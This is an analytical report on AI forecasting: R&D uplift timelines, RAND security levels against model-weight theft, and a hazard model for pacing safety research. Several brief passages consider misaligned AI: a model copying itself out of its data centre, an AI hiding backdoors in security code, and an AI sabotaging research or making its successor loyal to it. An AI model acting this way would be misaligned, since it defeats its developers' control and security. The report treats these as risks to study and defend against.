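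Surveys may measure the growth rate of uplift better than its level. If staff always exaggerate the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 by the same factor, the level will be too high but the doubling time will still be right. Anthropic's staff first reported an uplift of 1.25, then 4 seven months later, so the excess over 1 grew from 0.25 to 3. That implies a doubling time of about two months, which Lifland and colleagues lengthened to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for researchers who think the growth is slower.

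The other new anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The team extends this relationship and guesses how much revenue the leading company would have when it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, and the team assumed that this growth would slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, tenfold uncertainty about the required revenue makes the milestone's date uncertain by about 15 months.

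With Kokotajlo's estimates, the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement should probably add only a little confidence, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods and all three use the same projection of effective compute. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but admitted it may have leaned towards its existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift values.

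The August forecasts were slightly earlier than the previous ones. They assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically possible, so a government pause would not count as evidence against them. Halstead also thought the model was overconfident, so he lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 percent.

### The November 2026 forecast

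The forecasts changed much more three months later. On 5 November METR published its review of Anthropic's progress, which gave the roughly twofold speed-up a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Anthropic was using more compute, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

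Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of such a speed-up by then had been less than 4 percent.

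Raising overall progress 1.7-fold takes much more than a 1.7-fold increase in productivity, because research also needs compute. In the throughput formula of the AI Futures Model, with α at 0.5 and compute fixed, 1.7 times the labour raises throughput by only 14 percent, and a 1.8-fold rise requires about 12 times the labour. Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, although such reports may be far too high.

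The post also uses the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Reaching it requires research taste as well as coding skill. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI surpassing top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

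| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid 2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
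| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last row uses a method called filtering, in which Lifland and colleagues kept the model's equations and parameter ranges unchanged and discarded every simulated run that didn't match METR's finding. The surviving runs had very low probability in the original model, so the February date depends on the model's least tested combinations of parameters. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later, because many of the runs that met the November condition were accelerating too steeply to meet the May one.

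In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The evidence for this is mixed. Halstead cited preliminary, unpublished results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But models did badly when METR asked them to design evaluations, which is closer to what a researcher does.

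Most of the methods in the table point to 2027, but they are less independent than they look. Several use Anthropic's internal data or staff reports, and the filtered model uses METR's estimate directly. Fast growth also brings the dates closer together, even when forecasters disagree about what the milestone requires. If effective compute grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, a disagreement of three orders of magnitude about the threshold moves the date by about 30 months. Doubling the growth rate would cut that to about 15.

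Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, the most important input, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public report, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the reasoning could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. METR's caution about easily checked tasks also matters here, because a Superhuman AI Researcher would need judgement as well.

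The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks much of the update was overdue, since the companies had been describing rapid internal progress for months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's finding is good evidence that these forecasts of AI's current effect on research were too low. It is weaker evidence for a particular month in 2027, because that also depends on how much further AI has to improve before it can replace the researchers, which the study didn't measure.

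## Security levels and the theft of models

A rival can steal a leading developer's results instead of repeating its research. The most direct target is a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's restrictions. A rival can also steal the methods behind the model and use them to train its own. Scenario builders therefore need a variable for how well a developer protects its weights and methods. AI 2027 uses RAND's security levels for this.

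### RAND's attackers and levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts hacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by their staff, time, budget and existing access. It defines each security level as the protection a system needs against the class with the same number. It also gives a benchmark for each level, a list of the minimum measures that such a system would probably have.

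| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget, up to | Examples from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million | Restricted software interface to the weights, two independent security layers |
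| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, one year | $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it. OC3 covers insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who may have little money or hacking skill but already have access to sensitive systems. RAND groups them with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment.

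To decide which defences belong at which level, RAND listed 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. Experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND put the defences against each method in the lowest level whose attackers had a score above 1 for that method. For example, eight of the methods scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a system built only to stop those three classes doesn't need defences against these eight methods. RAND then revised the lists in further rounds of consultation.

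The levels rest on expert opinion. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Records of past attacks can't resolve this disagreement, because the most advanced operations often stay secret. RAND also words its claims more cautiously at the higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely" stop its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible with the technology then available.

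### Levels for research insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It keeps the five classes of attacker and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5.

Insights are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep a model's weights, which take up terabytes, on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Some are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The 20 experts in the study worried most about people, for example an employee who takes a bribe or talks too freely at a conference.

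The main defence is to divide the research into compartments, so that nobody knows all of it. At ISL2, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and ISL4 separates the compartments with encryption. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and researchers may have to live on site. Dividing the work makes research harder, because it often requires combining ideas from different projects.

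A company can protect its model weights much better than its insights, or the reverse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses security level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. A quantitative model with a single security variable cannot represent this difference.

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, is turning RAND's top level into detailed requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware. They expect a company to need SL5 mainly when it is close to fully automating AI research.

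The draft requires a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights stay on this network in "weight enclaves", each of which occupies a single building and runs only approved code. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent a thief from copying the weights quickly even if every other defence failed. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives.

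Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that some security measures could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. Security can therefore reduce the compute available for a single training run. A scenario that raises a company's security level without slowing its research may omit this effect.

### AI 2027's security forecast

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, one of the AI 2027 supplements, used RAND's levels to forecast security over time. He made separate forecasts for weights (WSL) and algorithmic secrets (SSL), a year before Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their insight levels. He also replaced RAND's vague "likely" with a 95 percent chance. A company at a given weight level has that chance of holding off an attacker of the matching class who tries to steal the weights in under two months. A company at a given secrets level has the same chance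 of keeping such an attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes of the past month's research.

Dean's table covers OpenBrain and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. The hacking horizon is a 50 percent time horizon for hacking tasks, with task length measured by how long a top five-person team would need.

| Date | OpenBrain weights | DeepCent weights | OpenBrain secrets | DeepCent secrets | OpenBrain hacking horizon | DeepCent hacking horizon |
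|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| December 2025 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 50 minutes | 12 minutes |
| December 2026 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| April 2027 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 24 hours | 10 hours |
| August 2027 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 400 hours | 100 hours |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours |

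Dean bases these paths on incentives. American companies do little about security in 2025 because they benefit from letting many employees use the weights. In 2026 their models become good enough at AI research to be worth protecting. China centralises its AI projects in mid-2026 and moves them to a single guarded zone, partly because it fears American sabotage. China's security is therefore better than OpenBrain's for most of 2027.

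The security of secrets depends heavily on how many people know them. OpenBrain has 2,000 employees with privileged access in December 2026, and Dean assumes 20 of them are leaking to China. By December 2027, AI does most of the research, so only 100 employees still have access, and none are leaking. In Dean's text, OpenBrain reaches the top secrets level in 2028, after several more months of work, but in the table it reaches that level in December 2027.

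Secrets are also much smaller than weights, which Dean argues makes them harder to protect. He compares 1 kilobyte of secrets with 2 terabytes of weights a month and calls the difference about a million times. It is actually about two billion times, which strengthens his argument.

Dean polled security professionals at two workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. That 78 percent is the share of respondents who agreed, and it can't be used as the probability of theft because they might have ranged from barely convinced to almost certain.

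In a second poll in January 2025, ten participants gave an average probability of 51 percent that 200 carefully selected researchers on an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person. If each researcher posed the same risk in a group of 100, the chance would be about 30 percent. Cutting staff therefore lowers the risk, but the forecast of no leakers among the last 100 also depends on better vetting or some luck.

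### What a theft changes in the scenario

DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain until early 2027, when China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. A modeller can represent the theft as an immediate jump in DeepCent's capability to that of the stolen model, which shrinks OpenBrain's lead to roughly the time DeepCent needs to get the model running. DeepCent's AI R&D progress multiplier rises from 1.5 in December 2026 to 4 in April 2027.

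The usual growth equations then apply again. A thief doesn't get the leader's chips along with the weights, so the gap can reopen. By December 2027 OpenBrain's multiplier is 1,000 and DeepCent's is 200. The theft also prompts the American government to help OpenBrain improve its security, which makes another theft harder.

Stolen insights affect a different variable, software efficiency. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these insights can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if it has the chips and engineers to use them, but don't give it a finished model. If software efficiency triples every year, stealing six months of missing insights would help a rival as much as multiplying its compute by about 1.7. The same theft would matter much more if AI made algorithmic progress five times as fast, because six months would then contain 30 months of ordinary progress, equivalent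 to multiplying compute by about 16.

The scenario also includes sabotage by hacking. By December 2027, American attacks cut DeepCent's progress multiplier by 40 percent, while Chinese attacks cut OpenBrain's by 5 percent. These figures are guesses too, although Dean checked the first against a poll about how large an advantage in hacking skill such a slowdown would require.

### From a level to a chance of theft

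RAND's levels are ordinal, so the decimals in Dean's table have no defined meaning. The attacker's budget doesn't give them a consistent one, because it rises tenfold from class 1 to 2, a hundredfold from 2 to 3, tenfold from 3 to 4 and a hundredfold from 4 to 5. On a logarithmic scale, half a level above 3 would mean an attacker with 3.2 times the budget, while half a level above 4 would mean one with ten times. Dean also publishes a version with whole numbers, which rounds OpenBrain's 3.8 in April 2027 down to 3.

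A modeller can avoid this problem by converting each level into a hazard rate. If the hazard is steady:

Monthly hazard = −ln(chance of holding) ÷ number of months

If SL5 means an 80 to 90 percent chance of protecting the weights for two years against a top-priority state attack, the monthly hazard of theft is about 0.9 percent (0.223 ÷ 24) at 80 percent protection and about 0.4 percent (0.105 ÷ 24) at 90 percent.

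Dean's definition, a 95 percent chance of holding for two months, implies a different hazard, about 2.6 percent a month while the attack continues. If attacks continued for two years, the company would have only a 54 percent chance of keeping the weights. Two forecasters could therefore agree that a company had reached SL5 and still use hazards that differed by a factor of three to six.

The number of attacks matters as well. For each class of attacker:

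Monthly hazard = attempts per month × chance that each succeeds

A company at level 4 might stop 95 percent of OC4 attempts. If it faced one such attempt a year, its annual chance of losing the weights would be 5 percent. With the same security and ten independent attempts a year, it would be 40 percent. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 operations of this class a year, but not how many would target one AI company.

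The total hazard also includes attackers whom the level was not meant to stop. A company at level 3 might face an OC3 attempt every two months, each with a 5 percent chance of success, which adds 2.5 percent a month to the hazard. If a state also mounts a top-priority attack every two years on average, with a 60 percent chance of success, that adds another 2.5 percent a month. The company would then have about a 45 percent chance of losing its weights within a year. A modeller who counted only OC3 attackers would get 26 percent.

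Dean makes one explicit conversion of this kind, for the risk that an AI copies itself out of its own data centre. Based on the poll results, DeepCent's model of December 2027 would have about a 50 percent chance of succeeding. Dean uses his own judgement to lower this to 10 percent, because the data centre has level 5 security by then.

### Attackers who use AI

A company's security level can fall even if nothing inside the company changes, because the level depends on what attackers can do. RAND's scores describe how feasible attacks were in 2024, and RAND expected some of the scores to change substantially.

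In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain's AI can, in August 2027, do the hacking that a team of 250 top professionals could do in a working day. That is more people than RAND assumes for an entire OC4 operation. A criminal group with such an AI could therefore have the technical skill of a much higher class, though it would still lack a state's spies and access to communications networks. A model that keeps the hazard at each level constant would underestimate the danger as AI improves, unless defenders gained just as much from AI.

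The evidence for the hacking forecast comes from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions. The fastest human teams took between 2 minutes and 25 hours to solve each problem. Competition problems are better specified than real attacks, and the organisers make sure each one can be solved. Dean therefore assumes that an AI able to solve all 40 would have a hacking horizon of only 5 hours.

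OpenBrain's AI reaches that point in December 2026, and the benchmark can't measure further improvement. From then on, Dean extrapolates from the progress multiplier, assuming that skill at AI research and skill at hacking rise together. His figures imply that each tenfold rise in the multiplier lengthens the hacking horizon about 50-fold. Because he derives the attacker's skill in 2027 from the forecast of research speed, an error in that forecast carries over into the security forecast. A real AI might also improve much faster at research than at hacking, or the reverse.

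### Whether a company could reach SL5 by late 2027

Dean projects that OpenBrain, with extensive government help, will take about 12 months to raise the security of its model weights from level 3 to level 5 (SL5). The security professionals he polled were less confident, giving on average a 41.5 percent chance that a data centre on the scale of OpenAI's Stargate would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised this estimate because, in the scenario, AI progresses faster and the government gets involved earlier. In the November 2024 poll, 15 of 27 respondents disagreed that the government could bring a whole frontier AI project to SL5 in under six months, even with a budget of more than $100 billion.

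AI labour can search for software flaws and watch for suspicious behaviour around the clock. It can also replace many of the researchers who would otherwise need access, which removes a large source of risk. These are good reasons to expect companies to improve security faster than they have so far.

Using AI to speed up software work doesn't remove the longest delays in reaching SL5. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies can't add the necessary buildings and hardware at short notice. AI chips with the required security features take years to develop, and at the time of the draft Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on a separate processor for part of their protection. If a secure building takes 18 months and the software, developed in parallel, takes 12, AI that finishes the software in one month doesn't bring the completion date forward. The Task Force wants companies to be able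 to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to, but this requires them to prepare years ahead.

Replacing researchers with AI also creates a new kind of insider threat. Dean notes that an AI asked to write security code could hide a backdoor in it. Thiergart and colleagues recognise this threat, but their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at it.

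Late 2027 therefore looks too early for full SL5 unless a company began the construction and hardware work well in advance. A company could get some of the benefit sooner by limiting how fast data can leave its data centres. In AI 2027, OpenBrain closes many high-bandwidth connections after the theft, so another theft like it would take more than three months. Such limits work best for large models. At 5 terabytes a month, a thief would need two months to copy a 10-terabyte model but only two weeks to copy a 2.5-terabyte one. A trend towards smaller models, or better compression, would weaken the protection.

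### What companies disclose about their security

Companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defences secret, so outsiders mostly have to estimate their current security levels. Dean's forecast starts from estimates for December 2024. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for protecting model weights, assuming that about 1,000 employees at such a company could work with the weights. He thought Google might be at level 3.

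Companies' own safety policies are hard to translate into RAND's levels. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* criticised a change that Anthropic made in 2025 to ASL-3, the third of its own safety levels. Anthropic stopped requiring protection against theft by employees who had any access to systems that process model weights, about a week before it announced that ASL-3 protections were in place. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt pointed out that outsiders didn't know how many employees had this access. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so a modeller can't infer from the shared number that ASL-3 is equivalent to SL3.

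The timing of security upgrades also matters, because Anthropic's ASL-3 security had to protect every model below the ASL-4 capability threshold, including one just short of it. Greenblatt argued that a rival who obtained such a model could already use it to speed up AI research considerably, and that even ASL-4 security would not withstand a high-effort attack by a state.

Companies could provide better evidence by publishing the results of staged thefts, which are already part of RAND's SL4 benchmark. If 59 independent attempts all failed, a company could claim with 95 percent confidence that such attempts succeed less than 5 percent of the time, which is Dean's standard. These tests would cost at most $590,000 with OC2 attackers but could cost up to $59 billion with OC5 attackers, so any claim to have reached SL5 will have to rest largely on expert judgement.

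## Safety research as a stock that lowers catastrophe risk

A developer can prevent its models from being stolen and still lose control of them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this problem using the safety range, which covers the capabilities that developers can build and use safely, and the capability frontier, which marks the most capable AI that exists. Development is safe only while the safety range extends beyond the frontier. Safety research extends the range, and developers can hold the frontier back by slowing development, which Carlsmith calls capability restraint. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he argues that the hard questions are whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries.

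OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits that follow a similar rule. Labs would stay below each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be.

Neither the safety range nor Pachocki's milestone has an agreed unit, so nobody can yet numerically compare them with the frontier. Gan's model replaces the boundary between safe and unsafe with a hazard rate. In the model, every level of capability carries some danger of an irreversible loss of human control, and safety knowledge reduces that danger.

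### Gan's equations

The model starts with compute, which grows at a constant rate G:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(Gt)

Doubling every six months makes G about 0.116 a month. The lab divides all its compute among customers (share i), capability research (x) and safety research (s). In the worked scenario, a lab at full speed gives 45 percent to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. The safety share is close to Anthropic's, which was about 4 percent of total compute. The customer share looks high, since Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its compute bill on customers in the first half of 2026.

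Capability research raises the index F from 0, at the Automated Coder, to 1. Ḟ is the amount that F rises per month:

Ḟ = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

φ(F) (phi) is the research productivity of a model of capability F, which rises tenfold over the takeoff period.

Gan uses S for safety knowledge, not for software efficiency:

Ṡ = σ × y(s)

σ (sigma) is the knowledge that a month of safety research adds at the usual 5 percent share. Gan measures knowledge by the protection it gives, so adding ln(2), about 0.693, to S halves the hazard. The fitted value of σ is 0.0861 a month, which means that each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The multiplier y(s) shows how much faster the lab learns when it gives safety a larger share:

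y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s ÷ 0.05)

A lab that puts 20 percent of its compute into safety learns at 1.5 times the usual speed, and one that puts in all of it learns at 2.74 times the usual speed. A lab that puts in none still learns at half the usual speed, for example by studying the models it has deployed.

This formula depends on the share of compute, not the amount, so the eightfold growth in compute over an 18-month takeoff period speeds up capability research but not safety research. That seems too pessimistic, because some safety experiments also need a lot of chips. Gan tests a version in which safety research also benefits from growing compute, and every pacing rule Gan compares lowers risk more in that version.

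The last equation combines capability and knowledge into the monthly hazard λ (lambda):

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

### State hazard and step hazard

The term h(F) is state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of capability F in use. The longer a deployed model runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. The term k(F) is step hazard, the danger per unit of capability gained. It comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Multiplying k(F) by Ḟ, the capability gained per month, gives the step hazard per month.

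Slowing down increases total state hazard and leaves total step hazard unchanged. Suppose a lab crosses a stretch of capability without learning anything about safety. State hazard is 0.02 a month, and the steps add 0.1 in total at any speed. If the crossing takes 5 months, the total hazard is 0.2, which gives an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. If it takes 10 months, the total is 0.3 and the chance is 26 percent. The slower crossing is safer only if the lab's research in the extra months cuts that total of 0.3 by more than a third.

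A full pause can lower risk even if safety research achieves nothing. Compute keeps growing while the lab waits, so the lab later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard and removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. If the pause starts after month 12.8, it raises the risk, because the model in use is already too dangerous.

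This result assumes that the hazard of each step, per unit of capability, is the same at any speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, even an early pause could do harm. The AI Futures Project has a related worry that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapses.

### The knowledge that a ceiling requires

The regulator in Gan's model promises to keep the monthly hazard at or below a ceiling, set at 0.0492 in the scenario, and to let no milestone fall more than 12 months behind the full-speed schedule. The 12 months represents the time a rival would need to catch up. Takeoff takes 18 months at full speed, so the lab has at most 30 months to reach the final level of capability.

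Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month. At that rate, catastrophe would take about 11 days on average. The lab has to bring this down to the ceiling:

Required S = ln(2.82 ÷ 0.0492) = 4.05

This is a 57-fold reduction, or about 5.8 halvings. With all compute in safety research, the lab learns 0.236 a month (0.0861 × 2.74), so it needs 17.2 months (4.05 ÷ 0.236), which fits within the 30 months.

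The regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is. If productivity is half the fitted value, the same knowledge takes 34 months, and no policy can meet both commitments. The lowest productivity at which a policy could meet both is 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57 of the fitted value. Even this figure is optimistic, because it assumes that no compute goes to developing the model and ignores step hazard.

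A lab that stayed exactly at the ceiling of 0.0492 for 30 months would still have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan simulates a lab that develops at full speed until it reaches the ceiling in month 13 and then slows down just enough to stay there. Its chance of catastrophe is 64.5 percent at the fitted productivity, compared with 75 percent for a lab that never slows down.

### Learn first, then replay

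A lab can do much better under the same ceiling by doing safety research before the danger rises. In Gan's learn-then-replay policy, the lab spends up to 12 months on safety research alone and then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. If the lab waits a year, its compute has quadrupled, so that path takes an eighth of its compute instead of half. In the most cautious version, the lab uses the other seven eighths for safety research and gives customers nothing until month 30.

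At full pace, step hazard at the end equals state hazard, so the lab must halve the hazard once more and needs 4.74 units of knowledge instead of 4.05. The cautious version produces 4.74 units if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that threshold, the first year contributes 1.96 and the following 18 months 2.78. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value, Gan can neither offer a policy that works nor prove that none exists.

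| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe at fitted productivity | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to a 5% safety share | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
| Cheapest replay policy if productivity is at least the fitted value (learn for 7.5 months) | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

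Productivity in the table is relative to the fitted value. Even at the lowest productivity that works, the cautious version's catastrophe risk is only 8 percent.

Serving no customers for 30 months reduces total services over five years by only 13 percent, because most of those services come in the later years, when compute is much larger. The calculation assumes that the lab's compute grows 32-fold during those 30 months without revenue from customers. A real company would need investors or a government to pay for the chips. The policy that gives up the fewest services has less of this problem, since it serves no customers for 7.5 months and then gives them 39 percent of compute.

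Learn-then-replay also assumes that early knowledge stays useful, which is probably the most doubtful assumption behind the policy. The lab does its first year of research on an Automated Coder, and the results have to protect the lab from much more capable AI. A method for reading a model's reasoning, for example, may stop working when developers change the way models reason. If half of the knowledge stops working over the takeoff period, the cautious version needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity, so it fails even if the fit is exactly right.

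### Whether to wait for better research tools

A lab could also pause later, when it has more capable AI to help with safety research. For a short pause followed by the same development path, Gan calculates the value of a month as:

Hazard saved = knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

At the start of the takeoff period, with research at its usual share, this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. The value falls as development continues and turns negative at month 15.9, because the current model gets more dangerous and new knowledge has less remaining hazard to prevent.

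Gan then varies two assumptions for a 12-month pause in which the research compute moves to safety.

| Productivity of safety research at the end, relative to the start | Knowledge that stays useful | Best month to pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15% |
| 3 times | All | 0 | 15% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31% |
| 3 times | Half | 9.2 | 27% |

Better research tools alone don't justify waiting, because early knowledge protects the lab for longer. Waiting helps substantially only when research becomes more productive and early results also lose value. Even then, starting at once would leave a risk of 30 percent, so getting the date wrong by nine months adds about three percentage points to the risk. If the lab returns to a 5 percent safety share afterwards, none of these pauses is long enough under the scenario's ceiling.

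### The AI Futures Project's options for pacing

Gan's scenario takes most of its judgements from the AI Futures Project's August proposal for pacing American AI companies. The project wrote the proposal in about a week and describes it as tentative. The proposal has four options, and the project would generally start with the simplest.

The simplest, a temporary pause with all compute serving customers, needs little preparation but stops safety research as well.

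Another option is to set minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of that safety research, with limited exceptions, so a company that used the safety share for capability research would be paying for work that benefits its competitors. Auditors would not have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which Dean and Larsen's November proposal for reallocating compute requires. However, researchers may avoid using a company's secret production code, which could make their work less relevant to its real models. The project suggests starting with about 5 percent and raising the share once the arrangement works.

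Instead of minimum shares, companies could do AI research using only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would have the largest effect if AI were speeding up research quickly. It would also delay when an AI is capable enough to sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself.

For the long term, the project prefers a cap on risk, such as 1 percent a month for each company. Third-party assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk in advance, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company could stay under the cap without slowing down, for example by withdrawing a model it caught misbehaving or by using safer but less efficient algorithms. The project admits that companies would pressure the assessors and that a malicious government could use such subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked.

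Gan compares versions of these options that each delay milestones by at most a year. The table shows how many percentage points each version adds to or subtracts from the starting 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | Research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
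| Pause, with all compute serving customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Older models for AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| Risk ceiling | −10.5 | +24.5 | No figure |

These results seem to contradict the AI Futures Project, which prefers a well-run risk cap to minimum shares. The project objects that minimum shares mostly add time early in the takeoff, when risk is low and AI is less useful for research. In Gan's model, time added early is valuable because safety knowledge lasts.

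The comparison is unfair to the risk cap in two ways. First, Gan's simulated lab can respond to the cap only by slowing down and moving compute to safety, so the model omits the other measures that make the project prefer a cap. Second, the lab responds only once it reaches the cap. Learn-then-replay meets the same cap with far lower risk, which suggests that a regulator should ask companies how they plan to stay under a cap as well as whether they are under it today.

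### Where the scenario's numbers come from

The AI Futures Project offers the 18-month takeoff period, the 75 percent risk at full speed and the year of delay "for the sake of example". It says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend).

The 18-month takeoff period is at the slow end of the AI Futures Model's published medians for this stretch, which range from 9 to 18 months. The model's 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. When Gan doubles the takeoff period to 36 months, the minimum productivity falls from 0.57 to 0.50, and the minimum for learn-then-replay falls from 0.69 to 0.59. The cautious version then reduces services over five years by 43 percent, because customers get nothing for four years.

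The project also estimates that a risk cap enforced by assessors could reduce the 75 percent to around 40 percent while America stayed ahead of China. Gan uses this estimate to fit the productivity of safety research, treating the whole policy as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual 5 percent share and no growth in compute. A 40 percent risk corresponds to a total hazard of 0.511. The pause accounts for 0.018 of that, so a year of research has to reduce the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, which gives the 8.3 percent a month.

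Gan states that this mapping is an assumption. It probably makes safety research look too productive, because the fit attributes all of the project's risk reduction to ordinary research, when some of it would come from withdrawing dangerous models, monitoring them more closely and using safer designs.

The result is sensitive to the 40 percent estimate for the pause. The following figures come from solving Gan's equations with other estimates for the same pause, keeping the risk at full speed at 75 percent and the ceiling at 0.0492.

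| Risk after the 12-month pause | Later hazard removed per month of research | Minimum time to meet the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.0% | 14.4 months |
| 40% (Gan's fit) | 8.3% | 17.2 months |
| 50% | 5.8% | 21.7 months |
| 60% | 3.6% | 31.5 months |

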